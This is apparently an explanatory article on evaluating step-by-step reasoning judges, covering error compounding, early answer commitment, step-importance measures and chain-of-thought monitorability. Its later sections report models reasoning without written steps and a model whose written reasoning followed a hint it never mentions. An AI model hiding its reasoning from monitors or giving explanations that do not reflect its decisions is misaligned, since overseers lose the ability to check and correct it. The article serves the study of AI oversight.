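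The method splits the judge's work between two models. The first looks for possible errors in the whole solution and in smaller and smaller parts of it, always with the full text available. The second checks one proposed error at a time to decide whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. Checking a proposed error is easier than finding one, and the second model can discard many of the first one's false alarms.

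### Testing a prefix-only judge

None of these expert-labelled benchmarks compares a prefix-only judge with experts who were also limited to the prefix, but a tester could build a small one that does. Two experts would independently label each step before seeing the next, marking native and carried errors separately. They would then read the whole solution and record any labels they wanted to change. The tester would compare the judge's labels with the experts' first labels, and use the changes to see how much the later text affected the experts.

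At Hard2Verify's pace of 90 minutes per solution, two experts would spend a total of 120 hours on 40 solutions, not counting discussion, and those solutions might still contain few errors. With 100 faulty steps, a measured catch rate of 80% has a standard error of 4 points. If only 2% of steps are faulty, experts would have to check about 5,000 steps to find that many. Planted errors can supply the missing faulty steps, as long as the tester carries each error through the later steps and an expert confirms that it is wrong. The real solutions are then most useful for measuring false alarms.

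A judge that misunderstands a problem may get many steps of the same solution wrong, so its errors on those steps are not independent. The tester should therefore calculate the margin of error by repeatedly resampling whole solutions, or whole problems if some have several solutions. Grayzel resampled whole problems because the 200 proofs came from only 30 problems.

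## What step scores say about a chain's reliability

A step judge labels single steps, but people who rely on a model usually want to know whether the whole trace is correct. The simplest estimate assumes that each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, so a trace of t steps has no mistakes with probability pᵗ. At 99% per step, about 61% of 50-step traces have no mistakes.

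Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around. The length at which the share of flawless traces falls to s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Flawless 50-step traces | Length at which half the traces are flawless |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 7.7% | 14 |
| 99% | 60.5% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 693 |

Going from 99% to 99.9% looks like a minor gain on a test of single steps, but it makes the length ten times as long. Yann LeCun drew a gloomier conclusion from similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model is one that writes a token at a time.)

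The formula needs the true share of sound steps, which is not the share that a judge passes. With its error rates on Hard2Verify, GPT-5 would pass 93.7% of steps in traces where 99% were sound. Multiplying 93.7% over 50 steps gives about 4% instead of 61%. A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

share of sound steps = (m + b − 1) / (a + b − 1),

where m is the share of all steps that the judge passes, a the share of sound steps it passes and b the share of faulty steps it catches. The correction is fragile when errors are rare. If GPT-5 really passed 93.4% of sound steps instead of the measured 94.4%, the formula would put the share of sound steps at just over 100%.

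### Why steps don't fail independently

Mistakes cluster in hard problems. Suppose a model gets every step right on nine problems in ten and 90% of the steps right on the tenth. Its average step accuracy is 99%. If every problem were equally hard, about 60% of its 50-step traces would be flawless, but here about 90% are. As long as the steps within each problem are independent, differences in difficulty always make the share of flawless traces higher than an estimate based on the average.

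Models also repair mistakes. In the failed agent runs that Qi and colleagues studied, the agents had repaired more than half of their errors. If a model repairs a share r of its mistakes, the share of traces with no lasting mistake is

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ᵗ.

If each step has a 99% chance of being correct and half of all mistakes are repaired, 78% of 50-step traces contain no lasting mistake. Some lasting mistakes don't affect the answer, like the subtraction in the pen problem.

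A mistake can also make later mistakes more likely. Suppose a model's error rate is 1% until its first mistake and 10% from then on. The share of flawless 50-step traces stays at 61%, because a flawless trace never reaches the higher rate. But average accuracy per step falls to 97.1%, and multiplying that average over 50 steps gives only 23%, so the simple calculation underestimates the share of flawless traces. The extra mistakes all occur in flawed traces. They raise the average number of mistakes per trace from 0.5 to 1.4, and each one needs its own repair. A tester who measures accuracy only after correct steps, as a test with gold history does, would miss this increase.

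If experts have labelled whole traces, the tester can skip the multiplication and count the flawless ones. Multiplication is only needed to predict how the model will do on longer traces. Even then, it is better to use the rate of first mistakes (the share of so-far-flawless traces that go wrong at each position), because how models behave after a mistake doesn't affect it.

### Adding numbers for a hundred turns

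Sinha and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. They gave models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model was given a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required only repeating these two easy operations, with no outside knowledge or planning. They scored turns by the conditional convention, so a turn counted as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount.

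Seven Qwen and Gemma models did the task without writing out intermediate steps. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point. First-turn accuracy is a poor guide to later accuracy, however, because the total starts at zero and the first turn requires no addition.

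To find out why accuracy falls, Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of earlier turns with made-up answers, varied how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The smaller models did worse than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length alone lowers their accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as more of the earlier answers were wrong. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the earlier answers were all correct, but errors lowered their accuracy too.

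Sinha and colleagues attribute the effect to training, which teaches models to continue a text in the most likely way, since the likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. They report the same effect on three benchmarks for agents, which matters because few real tasks look like this one.

Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 was the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. They may have been unaffected because they did not use the record; their traces never referred to earlier answers. Deleting the record also helped models that don't think first, while telling them to check their answers helped only partly. If reasoning models in general resist bad records, that is another reason to doubt that carried errors explain o3-mini's collapse with its own history in ASCENT.

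In the final test, the models got all the words at once. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time.

| Model | Longest list | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |

The last column assumes that steps are independent and errors are never repaired. These are 2025 models, and current ones are much stronger, but the table still illustrates why step scores near 100% are hard to compare. The first and last models differ by 0.18 percentage points, which corresponds to lists 18 times as long, and a tester would need many thousands of labelled steps to measure that difference.

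### Stopping a trace early

The discussion so far assumes that the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer. But a model may settle on its answer before it writes the steps, or for reasons it never writes down. A step score would then describe an argument that had little to do with the answer.

One way to check is to cut the trace off early and make the model answer immediately. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cutting traces off before the first sentence and after each one. If the answer is the same at every point, the steps in between didn't change it. To filter out brief changes, they also did a count that included only changes lasting several sentences. The next table gives the percentage of traces with at least one lasting change.

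| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with numeric answers | 76.5 | 62.5 | 85.4 |
| Multiple choice | 33.0 | 26.9 | 36.4 |
| Writing a search query | 37.0 | 19.8 | 2.7 |
| Choosing a tool from a list | 1.2 | 0.0 | 3.9 |

The paper's headline result is that Qwen3-4B's answer changes in only 32% of cases on average, but the rate varies greatly between tasks. A model can often pick the right tool from a short list without working through steps, but it can rarely do a multi-step calculation without them.

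Datta and colleagues also found that Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its answer last changed. They call much of this text redundant, which may be too harsh, because some of it may be checking that found no reason to change the answer. The figure also relies on hindsight, because nobody can tell at the time that the answer won't change again.

They also report a fairer figure, from a small classifier trained on the model's internal state to decide when to stop, using nothing later than the current sentence. It saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2%.

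Garcia (2026) seems to find the opposite in *The Last Word Often Wins*, where models had committed to their final answer early in under 5% of cases. Differences between the tasks probably explain most of the conflict. Garcia worked mainly with mathematics problems, and the Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters got at most 10% of the grade-school problems right from the question alone. A model that can't answer without working through the problem can't have settled on the right answer at the start. Datta and colleagues' numeric problems show the same pattern. The two studies also used mostly different models and may define "early" differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

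### Writing a trace and reading one

Another common check is to damage some steps in a finished trace, show it to the model and see whether the answer changes. Garcia's main finding is that this check can mislead when the trace ends with a line such as "The answer is 9". For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, damaging the last third of the steps cut accuracy from 97% to 21% on traces with such a line, but only from 96% to 92% on traces without it. The first result alone would suggest that the answer depends mostly on the last steps.

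Garcia then varied the steps and the answer line separately. The table shows how often the model gave the right answer after reading each kind of trace.

| Steps | Answer line | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 95% | 98.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

These models mostly repeated the answer they were shown. Correct steps made them only a little less likely to repeat a wrong answer line. So the steps can appear to hardly matter in a damage test even if the model needed them when it wrote the trace.

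The effect seems to fade in larger models. When given correct steps and a wrong answer line, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model never gave the right answer, while a 32-billion-parameter one gave it 94% of the time. But Garcia used a more forceful wrong ending for the smaller model, so size may not explain the whole difference.

### Which steps move the answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the importance of each step without damaging anything. They have the model continue the trace 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it. The step's importance is

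P(original answer | prefix and step) − P(original answer | prefix).

This looks like the continuation method for labelling steps, but it compares each continuation with the model's own original answer, so it doesn't need an answer key. A step counts as consequential if it very probably raises or lowers the chance of reaching that answer by more than 10 percentage points.

For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with thinking off, only 1.8% of steps in the main test set were consequential. A step's wording often doesn't show whether it is consequential. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and this changed nothing. Later it wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. That step uncovered a sign error and raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

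Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text. They scored the models' rankings of the steps on a scale where 1 is perfect and chance is about 0.02. Because the labels are noisy, the highest achievable score is roughly 0.5 to 0.6. The best untrained judge, with 27 billion parameters, scored only one-ninth to one-sixth of that limit. Judges trained for the task reached 0.28 to 0.30 on traces with wrong answers, but only 0.07 to 0.10 on traces with right ones. Part of this gap may arise because models that went wrong often made up an answer in the last step, which gave the judges an easy clue.

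A judge that can't identify which steps mattered may still be good at identifying which are valid. A step can also be necessary but have no measured importance. In the pen problem, a capable model would reach 9 from almost any point, so every step would score about zero for importance, including the multiplication that the rest depends on. Du and colleagues make the same point about logic problems.

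They seem to forget it when they compare models with thinking on and off. With thinking on, 61% of traces had a good chance of success from the first step onwards, compared with 24% with thinking off. They take this to mean that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But each continuation from the first step includes all the thinking that follows, so the result shows that the model reliably finds the answer when it thinks, not that it already has the answer. Datta and colleagues' forced answers are a better test of whether it already has the answer.

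In another, more worrying experiment, they asked the small Qwen model, with thinking on, to judge who was in the wrong in 100 everyday disputes. The model gave the hinted verdict 95% of the time when the prompt included the hint, and 37% of the time when it didn't. With the hint, the share of traces with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. In most cases the hint had apparently settled the verdict before the model wrote any reasoning, and a step judge could have passed every sentence that followed.

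A model's confidence in its own text is no substitute for a step score. Developers often have a model write several solutions and keep the one to which it gives the highest probability. In *Reasoning or Fluency?*, Kim and Kim (2026) broke the links between steps while keeping each step fluent, and choosing by confidence remained almost as accurate. It stayed accurate even when they blocked the model from using earlier steps at all. They conclude that confidence mostly measures fluency. However, their result concerns which solution is chosen, so the confidence values may have fallen by similar amounts for all the candidates.

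### Reasoning that leaves no trace

Written steps matter most when a model needs them, and frontier models can increasingly do without them. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

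One of their tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models in the test could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. Both times estimate the problems' difficulty, not how long the models took. For comparison, the largest models that Sinha and colleagues tested in 2025 couldn't reliably add up more than six numbers from a list without writing any working.

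This will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models become better at reasoning without written steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. Developers pursue better prediction anyway because it makes models more capable in general.

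A tester can find out how much this matters for a given benchmark by running it with and without written reasoning. If a model gets 40% of the problems right without written reasoning and 95% with it, the writing must contribute something to many of the answers. If it gets 94% without, the written steps may still be correct, but they are weak evidence of how the model reached its answers. Garcia recommends a similar control before any test that damages steps. By this standard, most grade-school problems are now poor choices for studying how frontier models reason. Even when a model needs to write something, though, it may do part of the reasoning without writing it down, and a step judge can score only the written steps.

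### What a high score licenses

If a judge with known error rates passes every step of a trace, and a separate check finds nothing missing, readers can trust the written argument about as much as they can trust the judge, regardless of how the model found the answer. A proof that Lean accepts is valid even if the model guessed the result and worked backwards, and a student can learn from a sound solution wherever it came from.

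Step scores don't show what caused the answer. If a bank's model turns down a loan and gives five reasons, a step judge can confirm that each reason is true and that together they justify the refusal. The model might still have approved the same application from a different postcode. The trace could be free of errors even then, so the bank would have to change the postcode and run the model again to find out.

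A high step score is also weak evidence that the next answer will be right. Even if a judge that never errs finds no mistakes in 300 independent steps, the true error rate could still be as high as 1% per step, by the usual 95% limit of 3 divided by the number of steps. At that rate, 39% of 50-step traces would contain a mistake. Steps from the same trace aren't independent, so the real limit is higher. A tester who wants to predict how often the model will be right should give it new problems similar in kind and length to those users will bring, and count correct answers as well as sound steps.
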